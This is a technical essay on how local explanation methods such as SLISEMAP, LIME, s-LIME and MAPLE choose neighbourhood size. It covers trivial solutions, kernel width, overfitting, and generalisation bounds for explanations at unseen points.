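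In the toy case, each of the three correct rules is exact within its cluster, so moving the clusters further apart removes the remaining error. The unguarded loss then comes as close to zero for these rules as for 99 unrelated one-point fits, so it provides no basis for choosing between them. A real black box is seldom exactly linear within a cluster of useful size, so some error remains in the clusters and the one-point fits have a lower loss.

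### Leaving out the own point does not help

An obvious fix is to exclude each point from its own softmax, so that its local model has to fit other points. The denominator then sums over $k \neq i$, and the neighbours' weights add up to one however large the map becomes.

The weights still concentrate on the nearest neighbour as the map is scaled up. Suppose a point's nearest neighbour is 1 unit away and the next is 1.5 units away, so the second has about 61% of the weight of the first. On a map ten times larger, the distances are 10 and 15, and the second has 0.7% of the weight of the first. In the limit, the nearest neighbour has all the weight, the local model fits it exactly, and the data loss again reaches zero. If anything, the result is worse, because the explanation for one flat is now fitted only to a different flat and may not give the right price for the flat it is meant to explain.

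Requiring several neighbours would not be enough either, unless they outnumber the coefficients. Björklund and colleagues fitted SLISEMAP to 404 rows of the Boston data, using 13 features and an intercept, so each local model had 14 coefficients. Suppose the rows were split into 29 groups of up to 14, each with linearly independent inputs, and the groups were placed far apart on the map. The local models could then fit all 404 rows with a data loss close to zero, even if random numbers replaced the predicted prices. The groups would look like 29 tidy clusters on the map. The spread-out solution is the extreme case of this wider problem, in which each neighbourhood has too few points for the number of coefficients.

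### The collapsed solution

At the opposite extreme, all the points sit in one place. Every distance is zero and every weight is $1/n$, so fitting each of the $n$ local models is the same regression on the whole data set and gives the same global model. The data loss equals that model's total error over the data, about 22 in the toy case.

The two extremes arise in different ways. Spreading lowers the data loss to zero whatever the black box does, whereas collapse leaves the full error of the global model, which is zero only if the black box is itself linear over the data. Minimising the unguarded loss therefore does not favour collapse. Collapse becomes a risk only when someone adds a guard against spreading and makes it too strong.

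The collapsed solution is also the less misleading of the two. A global linear model has to fit all $n$ predictions, so its error is visible. It underfits and isn't local, but an analyst who notices that all the local models are the same will know what has happened. The spread-out solution has zero fidelity error at each local model's own point, which gives the analyst no sign of a problem.

### Two guards: a penalty and a fixed radius

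Björklund and colleagues posted two versions of the SLISEMAP paper in 2022, one in January and one in May, with different safeguards against trivial solutions. The January version adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared map coordinates. The penalty grows as points move away from the centre, so the map stops expanding when further expansion would increase the penalty more than it reduces the data loss. If the penalty is too weak, the points drift towards the spread-out solution, and if it is too strong, they crowd around the centre until the local models are nearly identical.

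The second version drops this penalty and fixes the size of the map instead:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z_i\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2} = z_{\text{radius}}.$$

The journal version (Björklund et al., *Machine Learning*, 2023; published online November 2022) keeps the radius constraint. The software enforces it by dividing the coordinates by their current radius each time it computes the loss. The overall scale of the raw coordinates then has no effect, so the algorithm adds a small term to keep the raw radius near one. This term looks like the old penalty but is there only for numerical stability.

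The second version gives no reason for the change. The reason may be that a penalty has to be weighed against the data loss, which depends on the units of the prediction. If an analyst records flat prices in thousands of euros instead of euros, the squared errors shrink by a factor of a million but the map coordinates don't change. A penalty that worked before would now shrink the map too much. With a fixed radius, multiplying the data loss by a constant doesn't affect which map has the lowest data loss, although the Lasso penalty on the coefficients still depends on the units. It is therefore much easier to find a default radius that works across data sets than a default penalty.

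As written, the constraint measures distance from the origin, so a map that puts all points on one spot 3.5 units from the origin satisfies it. This hardly matters in practice, because such a map has the same error as the global model, and the optimiser can lower that error by separating the points.

A more serious gap is that the radius limits only the average squared distance from the origin. With 1,000 points and a radius of 3.5, the squared distances must add up to 12,250. A single point 16 units out contributes 256 of that, or 2%. If all the others stay within 4 units of the origin, the outlying point has more than 99% of the weight in its own local model, so its explanation is fitted almost entirely to itself, even if the rest of the map looks reasonable. The radius prevents the data set as a whole from spreading out in this way, but a few unusual points can still become isolated, and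 these may well be the ones that an analyst most wants to understand.

### Which radius works?

Björklund and colleagues chose the map's radius by experiment. They fitted SLISEMAP with a range of values and plotted the fidelity error of the local models against the share of nearest map neighbours included, starting with only the point itself. With a good radius, the error should be close to zero for the point itself, unless the local model underfits, and should stay low for as long as possible as neighbours are added. If the map is too small, the error is high from the start, because the local models are nearly global and don't fit even their own points well. If the map is too large, the error starts at zero and then climbs steeply.

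Björklund and colleagues found that values between three and four worked well on all their data sets, which ranged from air quality measurements to simulated particle collisions. Plots of coverage pointed to the same range, and they chose 3.5 as the default. The default also suited maps with more than two dimensions, where the best values lay between 3 and 3.5. Extra dimensions lowered the loss slightly on some data sets, as one would expect, since a plane can hold only three clusters at equal distances from one another.

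Björklund and colleagues' maps of the Boston data show both failures. At small radii, there is one dense cluster in the middle, and its local models are almost identical. As the radius grows, the cluster breaks into smaller and smaller ones, and the models become more likely to overfit. At radii between three and four, the map shows a handful of distinct groups. When the researchers sorted the local models by their coefficients alone, they found much the same groups.

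The share of industrial land has a weak positive coefficient in most local models, but a strongly negative one in one cluster. That cluster contains more industry than the rest of the data, and Björklund and colleagues conclude that some industrial zoning may raise home values while too much lowers them. They may be right, but the cluster also has better access to highways, and in a small group of similar districts a linear model can shift an effect from one correlated feature to another. The change of sign doesn't confirm their explanation, but it is a good reason to query the black box about industry directly.

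Overfitting sets in at radii not far above four, well below what an even spread of points would suggest. If 1,000 points filled a disc evenly, then for a point near the middle, the other points' combined weight would be roughly $n/r^2$ times the point's own weight, where $r$ is the radius as defined above. The point itself would hold only about 1% of the total weight at $r = 3.5$, and about half at $r = 32$. But SLISEMAP can gather its points into small, tight clusters with wide gaps in between, and as the 29 groups showed, clusters with about as many points as coefficients are enough for a perfect but uninformative fit. According to the Slisemap software's tuning example, a larger radius allows more "independent clusters" to exist at once.

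These experiments support a radius in the range of three to four better than any precise value. The curves were computed on the same points used to fit the map, which gives near neighbours an advantage that fades as the share of neighbours approaches the whole data set. The value is also specific to this objective. The usage examples for the SLISEMAP library set the radius to 3.5 for the original method but 2.0 for SLIPMAP, a faster variant. The tuning example adjusts the radius and the penalties on the coefficients using held-out data, with a note that an analyst may still want to change the result by hand to make the map more readable.

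### What the physics and chemistry applications add

Seppäläinen, Björklund and colleagues, in *Using SLISEMAP to interpret physical data* (2024), applied the method to three scientific data sets. The first contains 31,637 organic molecules from atmospheric chemistry, with vapour pressures from a quantum-chemical simulation. The second contains simulated particle jets, which a random forest classifies as coming from a quark or a gluon. The third, QM9, contains about 134,000 small organic molecules with a calculated electron energy. They used the recommended radius of 3.5 for all three data sets without retuning it.

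This radius worked on samples of 1,000 points, and there is a reason to expect it to work on samples thirty times as large, though it may not. If the map keeps its shape and each region fills with more points, a local model's weight covers the same share of the data as before. That share contains thirty times as many points, while the number of coefficients stays the same, so overfitting is less likely at a fixed radius. More data doesn't reduce underfitting, because the neighbourhoods don't become narrower, and a larger sample might support a larger radius and finer distinctions. The three applications don't test this.

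There is evidence that 3.5 avoided the spread-out solution. In samples of 5,000 atmospheric molecules, the local models had an error of 0.020 both on their own points and on those points' nearest neighbours on the map. On QM9 the two errors were 0.025 and 0.035. Models fitted to single points would have had almost no error on their own points and a large error on the neighbours. The coefficients also agreed with established chemistry and physics. Chemical groups that form hydrogen bonds lowered the predicted vapour pressure, and jets that were wider or contained more particles counted as more gluon-like. Arbitrary coefficients would be unlikely to have the correct signs so consistently across clusters.

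Seppäläinen and colleagues also introduced a check relevant to the choice of radius. They shuffled the target values among the data points, ran SLISEMAP again, and divided the loss on the real data by the loss on the shuffled data. A ratio below one means the method has found some connection between features and targets, and all three data sets passed. The check is good at detecting a radius that is far too large. In the resulting spread-out solution, each local model fits a single point, which is equally easy for real and shuffled targets, so the ratio would be close to one. The check can miss a radius that is too small. In the toy case, a fully collapsed map would have a ratio of about 0.4, because even a single global model fits the real predictions better than shuffled ones.

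Seppäläinen and colleagues also checked whether individual points kept the same neighbours. They fitted SLISEMAP to pairs of samples that shared half their points, and compared which of the shared points lay within one unit of each other on the two maps. The neighbourhoods were reasonably stable for the particle jets but less so for the molecules, while the overall collection of local models was stable for all three data sets. They attribute the difference to points that several local models fit almost equally well, so that a small change in the sample can move a molecule from one cluster to another. Björklund and colleagues had seen the same thing on the Boston map, where some rows were fitted well only by nearby models and others by models in several distant regions. An analyst can therefore trust the set of rules on the map more than the assignment of a particular molecule to one of them.

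Positions in the sparse parts of the map call for the most caution. On QM9, most molecules cluster around a few centres, while a small number lie scattered between and beyond them. Seppäläinen and colleagues warn that local models in these sparse regions may differ greatly from those of the main clusters and are at risk of overfitting because they have few neighbours to fit. A radius chosen for the whole data set cannot prevent this. Before relying on the explanation of a scattered molecule, an analyst can check how much of its local model's weight falls on the molecule itself.

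## How wide should a neighbourhood be?

SLISEMAP has one radius for its whole map. With LIME and most other methods, the analyst sets the width of the neighbourhood directly, and no single width suits every question. For example, the black box $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ has one input and is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. Its tangent at zero has a slope of 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6, while the line that fits it best between −1 and 1 has a slope of about 0.99. If $x$ rises from zero to 0.01, the output rises by 0.058, where the tangent predicts 0.06 and the flatter line 0.01. If $x$ rises from zero to 0.5, the output rises by 0.49, where the tangent predicts 3 and the flatter line 0.50.

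LIME's kernel can produce any slope between these two. If an analyst spreads samples evenly along the line and weights them with this kernel, the fitted slope is

$$b(\sigma) = 1 + 5\,e^{-625\sigma^2}.$$

| Kernel width σ | Fitted slope | Share of the weighted variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.70 | 0.998 |
| 0.03 | 3.85 | 0.89 |
| 0.075 | 1.15 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

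The fit is excellent at both ends of the table and poor in the middle, where the neighbourhood covers roughly one ripple. The analyst can therefore use a fit score to avoid a width of 0.075, but not to choose between 0.01 and 1. That choice depends on the size of the change the user has in mind. A loan applicant who might earn €20 more a month and one who might double their salary may need different slopes for the same black box.

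### What LIME's default width does

According to Laugel and colleagues, LIME sets $\sigma = 0.75\sqrt{d}$ for tabular data with $d$ features. The width scales with $\sqrt{d}$ because distances grow with the number of features. If the features are independent and have a standard deviation of one, a random sample lies at a squared distance of about $d$ from the average data point. Its weight is then $e^{-1/0.5625}$, or 0.17, however many features there are. With a fixed width of 0.75 and ten features, the weight would be about 0.00000002.

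With the default brackets, every sample gets a weight of at least 0.17, which is high for a sample that could come from anywhere in the data. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, note that the default software measures distance between the bracket codes, so the squared distance is the number of features on which a sample falls in a different bracket. A flat that falls in a different bracket from the one being explained on every feature still gets a sixth of the full weight. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, conclude that this default can't count as truly local.

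Laugel and colleagues showed the consequences on the half-moons data set, which has 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a random forest on the data and applied LIME to three points in different places. The forest's boundary curves between the crescents, so its slope varies. But LIME's three lines had similar slopes, close to that of a single line through the whole data set, because features that matter everywhere masked those that matter only locally. For one point, LIME's line sloped upwards even though the nearest stretch of boundary slopes down.

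To measure this, they generated new points in a ball around each explained point and compared the classes the two models assigned. Agreement was lower in small balls than in large ones, the opposite of what one would want from a local explanation.

The alternative method moves the neighbourhood. It searches outwards from the explained point until it finds a point that the black box classifies differently, then draws samples evenly from a ball around this new point. The table gives the average agreement between the local model and the black box in small balls around the explained points. Agreement is measured by AUC, the chance that the local model ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other.

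| Data | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower width tuned for each data set | Samples around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A narrower kernel nearly closes the gap on the two-feature half-moons data but hardly helps on the others. The new sampling does much better, but a model fitted around the nearest boundary describes what would flip the decision. It may describe poorly how the predicted probability changes at the point being explained, especially if the boundary is far away.

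### Why a narrow kernel runs out of samples

A narrower kernel leaves LIME's samples where they were and only reduces their weights. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective number of samples,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \pi_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2},$$

which equals the actual number when all weights are equal and one when a single sample has all the weight. Suppose LIME draws 5,000 samples of standardised, independent features and explains the average data point. At a width of 0.5 with two features, the effective number is about 1,050. With ten features it is 2. Two samples can't determine eleven coefficients, so the analyst is back to the arbitrary fits of a single point. The default width keeps about 3,500 effective samples with ten features, but only by including most of the data set.

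In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on the wine data, which have 13 features. In the extreme case, a kernel width of 0.1, LIME returned a coefficient of zero for every feature. If distances are in standard deviations, a sample one unit away then has a weight of $e^{-100}$, so almost all the weight falls on the wine being explained, and an intercept equal to the prediction fits perfectly. Widening the kernel from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and LIME never accounted for more than about 60% of the variation in the forest's predictions, at any width, for the wines they show.

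For images, the ridge penalty makes matters worse. Tan and colleagues rewrite LIME's objective without weights by drawing the samples $z'$ from a distribution that already favours those near the own point:

$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(z) - v\cdot z')^2\big] + \frac{\lambda}{Z}\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

Here $z'$ records which segments of the picture are present, $z$ is the resulting picture, and $Z$ is the average weight of LIME's original samples. With $d$ segments and the kernel they analyse, $Z = \big((1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})/2\big)^d$. For twenty segments and the default width of 0.25, $Z$ is about one millionth, so a penalty of 0.001 acts like a penalty of about 1,000.

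Almost every draw from the new distribution is the intact picture, for which all the entries of $z'$ equal one. The solution is therefore close to

$$v_k = \frac{f(x)}{d + \lambda/Z} \quad\text{for every segment } k,$$

which is the one-point ridge fit from the multiplying example with every input set to one. If the black box gives the picture's class a probability of 0.9, each segment gets a coefficient of about 0.0008, whatever it shows. *LIME* users who see small, noisy differences between segments at this width are mostly looking at the luck of the draw. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) suggests that the penalty may also distort explanations of text when the kernel is narrow and the samples are few.

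### Drawing the samples nearby

Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME, draws samples close to the point being explained and weights them equally. For tabular data, the samples come from a normal distribution centred on that point with standard deviation $\sigma$. For images and time series, s-LIME fades each segment by a random amount of up to $\sigma$ instead of switching it off. Reducing $\sigma$ makes the perturbations smaller without reducing the number of useful samples. If the black box is smooth, the coefficients approach its gradient as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

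The gains were large on smooth black boxes. With the best average width for each method, the share of variation accounted for rose from 0.42 with LIME to 1.00 with s-LIME for a logistic regression on the Compas data on criminal defendants, and from 0.72 to 0.97 for a neural network on diabetes data. There was no gain for a deep network for images of handwritten digits, where LIME scored 0.57 and s-LIME 0.56.

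These scores need careful interpretation because a method that can shrink its neighbourhood will approach a score of one on any smooth black box, as with the tangent in the multiplying example. In the wine example, Gaudel and colleagues also computed the score on the same generated neighbours they used for fitting. Their test on sparse logistic regression is more convincing because the features that model uses are known. On the Compas data, s-LIME identified all of them, while LIME found about half.

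Decision trees and random forests don't benefit in the same way. Their output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the splits, so it doesn't change within a small enough neighbourhood, and s-LIME returns zeros. This explanation is accurate but useless to someone who wants to know what a realistic change would do. To answer that question, the analyst has to widen the neighbourhood until it includes some splits.

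Sampling near the instance also requires features that can change by small amounts. Gaudel and colleagues say that s-LIME can't handle text, because a word can only be present or absent. Tan and colleagues' reformulation for images has the same limitation if segments can only be on or off. At a width of 0.25, it drops any given segment about once in nine million draws. Sampling this way makes repeated runs converge sooner, but to the nearly uniform coefficients above.

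Tan and colleagues therefore also allow other sampling distributions, such as normal noise around the image. LIME's samples are far from local. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their typical distance from the original image was about 0.7 times the length of the image's pixel vector. They also lie on one side of the image, between it and whatever replaces the missing segments, so switching from black patches to blurred ones can change the explanation. Noise around the image avoids this dependence on the replacement.

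### A width at which a feature disappears

Between too wide and too narrow there can be a width that erases an important feature altogether. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for a linear black box with normally distributed features, LIME's brackets and no penalty. Their kernel is $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, with distances measured on the original values. If $a_j$ is the black box's true slope for feature $j$, LIME's average coefficient is

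$$\beta_j = -\,\frac{a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of samples in the own point's bracket and $\theta_j$ is proportional to the difference between their density at the bracket's upper and lower edges.

The coefficient is proportional to the slope, which Garreau and von Luxburg count as good news for LIME. But the factor $\theta_j$ can be zero. After weighting, the samples of feature $j$ centre on a compromise between the data mean $\mu$ and the own value $x_j$. When that centre coincides with the midpoint $c$ of the bracket, the density is the same at both edges. Solving for the width gives

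$$\nu^2 = s^2\,\frac{x_j - c}{c - \mu},$$

where $s$ is the feature's standard deviation. Such a width exists whenever the midpoint lies between the mean and the own value.

A standardised feature with an own value of 0.5 falls in the quartile bracket from 0 to 0.674, whose midpoint is 0.337, so the formula gives $\nu \approx 0.69$. At that width the coefficient is zero even if the feature determines the whole prediction. At $\nu = 1$ it is $0.13a_j$, and at $\nu = 0.5$ it is $-0.11a_j$, so a modest change of width reverses the sign. Both signs are arithmetically correct, because the coefficient compares the average prediction inside the bracket with the average outside it, and the kernel determines which outside samples count.

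*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) limits this result. In its setting, the size of the coefficients for a linear black box doesn't depend on the kernel width, so no width can cancel a coefficient. Changing the brackets can still cancel coefficients. In an example with ten features, going from four brackets per feature to five moved all the coefficients close to zero. This can happen when the data are symmetric around a middle bracket, because a linear black box then has the same average output inside and outside that bracket.

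### Choosing the width by leaving points out

Statisticians faced this choice long before LIME, in local regression and in geographically weighted regression, which fits a model at each location, for example to let the effect of floor area on house prices vary across a city. For a width $h$, a kernel $K$ and distances $d_{ij}$, the local model $\hat g_i$ at point $i$ minimises

$$\sum_j K(d_{ij}/h)\,\big(y_j - g(x_j)\big)^2 .$$

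Choosing $h$ by the average own-point error always favours a width of zero, for the same reason that SLISEMAP's map spreads out if nothing limits its size. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes point $i$ before fitting the model $\hat g_{-i}$ that has to predict it:

$$CV(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(y_i - \hat g_{-i}(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

For least-squares fits there is no need to fit each model twice, because

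$$y_i - \hat g_{-i}(x_i) = \frac{y_i - \hat g_i(x_i)}{1 - H_{ii}} .$$

$H_{ii}$ measures how far the fitted value at point $i$ moves when $y_i$ rises by one. If the error at point $i$ is only 0.1 but $H_{ii}$ is 0.98, refitting without that point raises the error there to 5.

Cross-validation has two weaknesses when used for explanations. First, it finds a width suited to the spacing of the data, which may not be the scale the user cares about. If the data points for the rippled line lie half a unit apart, no width can recover the slope of 6. Second, it scores predictions at the left-out point, whereas users read the coefficients. Suppose the black box is $x^2$, with data at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the point at 0 is left out. A narrow fit through the two nearest neighbours predicts 1 there, and an evenly weighted fit to all four remaining points predicts 2.5. The true value is 0, so cross-validation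 prefers the narrow fit, even though both fits have the correct slope of zero.

Someone with access to the black box can do better by generating test points. The analyst first fixes a distribution $Q$ of changes that the user cares about, and then picks the width with the lowest

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(g_\sigma(z), f(z))\big].$$

For the rippled line, steps of 0.01 lead to the steep slope and steps of up to one lead to the shallow slope. $Q$ must stay the same while $\sigma$ varies, because if the test region shrinks along with the kernel, the smallest width scores best on any smooth black box.

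One width may not suit every point. For a deep network on a set of star brightness curves, Gaudel and colleagues found that the best values of $\sigma$ for three examples were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. OptiLIME, an earlier method, searches for a width for each point, balancing the fit against agreement between repeated runs. Tuning the width may not be enough, though. In tests by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos on California house prices, OptiLIME accounted for 0.298 of the variation and ordinary LIME for 0.297.

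### Bending the local model instead

If a straight line fits a wide neighbourhood badly, an analyst can use a more flexible local model, but it may overfit. A decision tree with one leaf per sample, for example, reproduces every sample exactly because it fits each one separately. When the local model is flexible, it therefore matters a great deal whether fidelity is measured on fresh samples.

Shrestha and colleagues fit models made of hinges, which are lines that change slope at a knot. They draw samples from a ball around the point being explained and test six preset widths, from 0.1 to 4, including LIME's default. For scoring, they generate 50,000 samples in the same region, apparently separate from those used for fitting. To help separate the effect of the sampling from that of the hinges, they include LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling with a linear model. On average,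 LEMON's error was 47% below LIME's, and the hinges reduced the error by another 32%. A linear model therefore achieved much of the improvement over LIME.

The linear method, LEMON, had the lower error in 2 of 90 comparisons. The larger gap was for a neural network on the breast cancer data at the default width, where LEMON had an error of 0.228 and the hinge method 0.287. Overfitting could explain this, but so could a cap on the number of hinges. Errors at different widths aren't comparable, because the test region changes with the width. Low errors can also be misleading. For a simple probabilistic classifier on the same data, both methods had an error of 0.001 at the default width, probably because the classifier's output hardly varies there.

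Better fidelity doesn't guarantee a better explanation, either. Shrestha and colleagues report each feature's importance by combining the coefficients of all its hinges. Two hinges with coefficients of one reproduce $|x|$ exactly, but adding the coefficients gives 2, whereas the slope is −1 below zero and 1 above it.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use neural decision trees, which replace a tree's hard splits with gradual ones, and weight samples with LIME's kernel. On California house prices, the share of variation explained rose from 0.297 with a linear model to 0.960 with a neural tree. On Ames house prices, which have 80 features, it fell from 0.865 to 0.713. A tree needs many splits to imitate a sloping line in many dimensions, so a more complex model doesn't always fit more closely. Because Bouyahia and Kalogeratos don't give the kernel's width or state whether the samples used for scoring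 were new, it is hard to tell how much of the California result would carry over to other samples from the same neighbourhood.

### Probabilistic linear explanations

Koriche and colleagues keep the local model linear and limit it to a few coefficients, five in most of their experiments. The user sets the locality with a parameter $\sigma$ that works in the opposite direction to LIME's, so a larger value means a smaller neighbourhood. Each sample flips each of the −1/+1 features independently with probability

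$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma}} .$$

At $\sigma = 0$, each feature has a 50% chance of flipping. About a quarter of the features flip at $\sigma = 1$, and about one in seven at $\sigma = 1.75$.

They do test on fresh samples. Across 16 data sets with between 12 and 1,652 binary features, the error on new samples stayed within 0.005 of the error on the 5,000 samples used for fitting. A model with only five coefficients has little room to overfit. With their methods, performance on four representative data sets stopped improving at 1,000 to 5,000 samples, far fewer than their formal guarantees require (the next section discusses such guarantees).

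They also measure relevance error. They take the samples to which the explanation assigns the same total as the point being explained, and measure how far the black box's predictions for those samples differ from its prediction for that point. LIME had a higher relevance error than their exact solver on 15 of the 16 data sets and tied on the other, even where its fidelity error was lower. Its relevance error was typically 1.3 times the solver's.

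When Koriche and colleagues raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 1.75, the relevance error fell to about a third of its value on census income data and by a factor of 1.7 on two regression tasks. It did not fall steadily on the Compas data. Part of any improvement is automatic, because samples closer to the point being explained tend to have predictions closer to that point's prediction. At $\sigma = 5$ with twenty features, 87% of the samples would be exact copies of the point, where every explanation that their method allows is correct by construction. Even an explanation that assigns the whole prediction to the intercept, which is where their faster algorithm starts its search, would have a low fidelity error at that setting. Comparing each explanation with this intercept-only one at the same $\sigma$ would show how much of its low error comes from the features.

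## What does learning theory say about explanations at unseen points?

An analyst who can generate a local model's neighbours and label them by querying the black box has an easy cure for overfitting, which is to draw more of them. Koriche and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Let $k$ be the largest number of coefficients an explanation may have, $v^*$ the lowest fidelity error that any allowed explanation reaches on the samples, and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. With enough samples, the explanation that reaches $v^*$ has, with high probability, a relevance error of at most

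$$(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,(v^*+\varepsilon).$$

With five coefficients, the factor in front is 32 at $\sigma=0$, 4.8 at $\sigma=1$ and 2.2 at $\sigma=1.75$. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For their exact solver it doesn't depend on $\sigma$ at all, because every sample comes from the neighbourhood, however small that is. (For their faster algorithm it grows roughly as $e^{2\sigma}$.)

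MAPLE and SLISEMAP have no such supply, because they use real data points as neighbours. Each method fits all its local models to one sample, weighting the points differently for each model. Li and colleagues ask how well such models predict the black box's output at points outside the sample. Plumb and colleagues had already proved a bound for new points in their work on training black boxes to be locally explainable. But in their result, each new point gets the best possible linear fit over its own neighbourhood, so overfitting to a shared sample doesn't arise.

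### Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity

Testing a local model away from its own point involves two points: the source, for which the analyst made the model, and the target, where the model has to predict the black box. Ordinary neighbourhood fidelity, the neighbourhood error from the first section, starts from the source $x$. With $D$ for the data distribution and $N_x$ for the neighbourhood from which the targets $x'$ come, it is

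$$\mathrm{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x')-g_x(x'))^2\big].$$

Li and colleagues start from the target instead. They draw a target $x$ from the data, draw a source $x'$ near it, and ask how well the source's local model predicts the target:

$$\mathrm{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\big].$$

They call this mirrored neighbourhood fidelity. Like the ordinary version it is an error, so lower is better.

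To compute the ordinary measure for flats, an analyst takes a real flat's local model and tests it on invented variations of that flat, some of them absurd. For the mirrored measure, the analyst invents a variation of a real flat, fits a local model for the variation, and tests that model on the real flat, so all the test points are realistic.

The difference can be large enough to reverse a coefficient's sign. In an example from Li and colleagues, the black box is $f(x) = x_1 - \beta x_1x_2^2$, but $x_2$ is zero throughout the data, so $f$ equals $x_1$ at every real point. If the neighbourhood consists of normal noise around the origin with a standard deviation of one, the linear model with the lowest ordinary error gives $x_1$ a coefficient of $1-\beta$. With $\beta = 10$ that is −9, which has the wrong sign for every real data point. A model fitted to real targets gives $x_1$ a coefficient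 of 1.

Both numbers are correct. The black box does behave like the −9 on average over the noise, and a user who expects inputs of that sort should want to know it. But the mirrored measure also has a weakness, which Li and colleagues point out. If a third feature, $x_3$, always equals $x_1$ in the data and the black box ignores it, then $x_1$, $x_3$ and $-x_1+2x_3$ all predict every real point perfectly, even though the last assigns a negative effect to $x_1$, the only feature that affects the output. This is the same problem as with the one-point fit, here in a direction in which the data don't vary. A low mirrored error is evidence that an explanation predicts well at realistic points, but only indirect evidence about its coefficients.

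Rare points are also difficult because when a source lies where data are scarce, its local model mostly fits targets in the nearest well-populated region. Li and colleagues give disease diagnostics as an example of a field where the rare cases may be the ones that matter.

### How much do the neighbourhoods overlap?

Suppose the sample contains $m$ points, and write $p_i(x')$ for the density of the neighbourhood around data point $x_i$. Li and colleagues measure overlap by the disjointedness factor,

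$$\rho_S = \int \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x')^2}\;dx'.$$

If all the neighbourhoods coincide, the square root is their common density, and the factor is 1. If no two overlap, only one term of the sum is non-zero at any point, and the factor is $\sqrt m$. In a simplified intermediate case, where every neighbourhood is uniform over the same share $q$ of the data and every point belongs to equally many neighbourhoods, the factor is $1/\sqrt q$.

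The bound also depends on how flexible the local models are, usually measured by Rademacher complexity. This is a measure of how closely, on average, the best function in a class can match random labels of +1 or −1 on the sample points. If a class can match any labels, a good fit to the sample is no evidence of a good fit elsewhere. For linear models with coefficients of limited size, the complexity $\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ falls as $1/\sqrt m$.

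Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the draw of the sample,

$$\mathrm{MNF} \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_{x_i}}\big[(f(x_i)-g_{x'}(x_i))^2\big] \;+\; O\big(\rho_S\,\hat{\mathcal R}_S\,\ln m\big).$$

The average error of the explanations at unseen targets is at most their average error at the sampled targets plus a complexity term. This bound holds for all choices of local models at once, so it applies regardless of how the explainer produces them.

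In the proof, Li and colleagues first let every source point choose its own local model to match the random labels, which can only improve the match. This leaves a simpler problem at each source, with one linear model and one weighted sample. When a few points carry nearly all the weight, a linear model can match their labels almost perfectly, and the other points hardly affect the match. Averaging over the sources then combines the spread of the weights into the factor $\rho_S$.

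Take a sample of 10,000 points and ignore constants and logarithms, so that $\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ is about 0.01.

| Neighbourhoods | Sample points in each | Disjointedness factor | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Each holds 1% of the data | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| None overlap | 1 | 100 | 1 |

In every row of the table, the complexity term equals one over the square root of the number of sample points in a neighbourhood. For a local model that covers 1% of the data, a sample of 10,000 points therefore counts as no more than 100. The term also depends on the number of coefficients. For $d$ standardised features and a coefficient vector of length at most one, $\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ is about $\sqrt{d/m}$, and the term becomes the square root of the number of coefficients divided by the number of neighbours. In the 29 tidy clusters from the Boston data, which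 have 14 rows and 14 coefficients each, the term is 1.

The spread-out solution, in the last row of the table, has zero error on the sample, but its complexity term is so large that the bound guarantees nothing about other points. The collapsed solution, in the first row, has the smallest possible complexity term but the full error of a global model. Because the bound adds the error and the complexity term, it penalises both solutions. The loss that SLISEMAP minimises does not do this when nothing limits the size of the map.

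The theorem's constants are too large for it to certify a particular explanation. The full version multiplies the complexity term by $8B\ln m$, where all predictions lie between $-B$ and $B$. With $B=1$ and 10,000 points, that multiplier is about 74, so neighbourhoods of 1% have a term of 7.4, although a squared error between two numbers in that range can't exceed 4. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take about 240 million points. The theorem is still useful for showing how generalisation depends on width and sample size. A large term also doesn't prove that explanations are bad. If the black box is exactly linear, local models fitted to twenty points each will be right everywhere, but the bound doesn't take that into account.

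### What more features do to the overlap

Li and colleagues warn that on images, the usual neighbourhoods hardly overlap at all, which makes the bound trivial. A case that can be solved exactly shows how fast this happens. Let the $d$ features be independent and normal with a standard deviation of one, and let each neighbourhood be normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. As the sample grows, the disjointedness factor approaches

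$$\Big(1+\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{d/4}.$$

The sample needed for a complexity term of 0.1, again without constants or logarithms, is 100 times the square of this factor.

| Features | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 900 |
| 10 | 24,000 | 5.9 million |
| 20 | 5.9 million | 350 billion |

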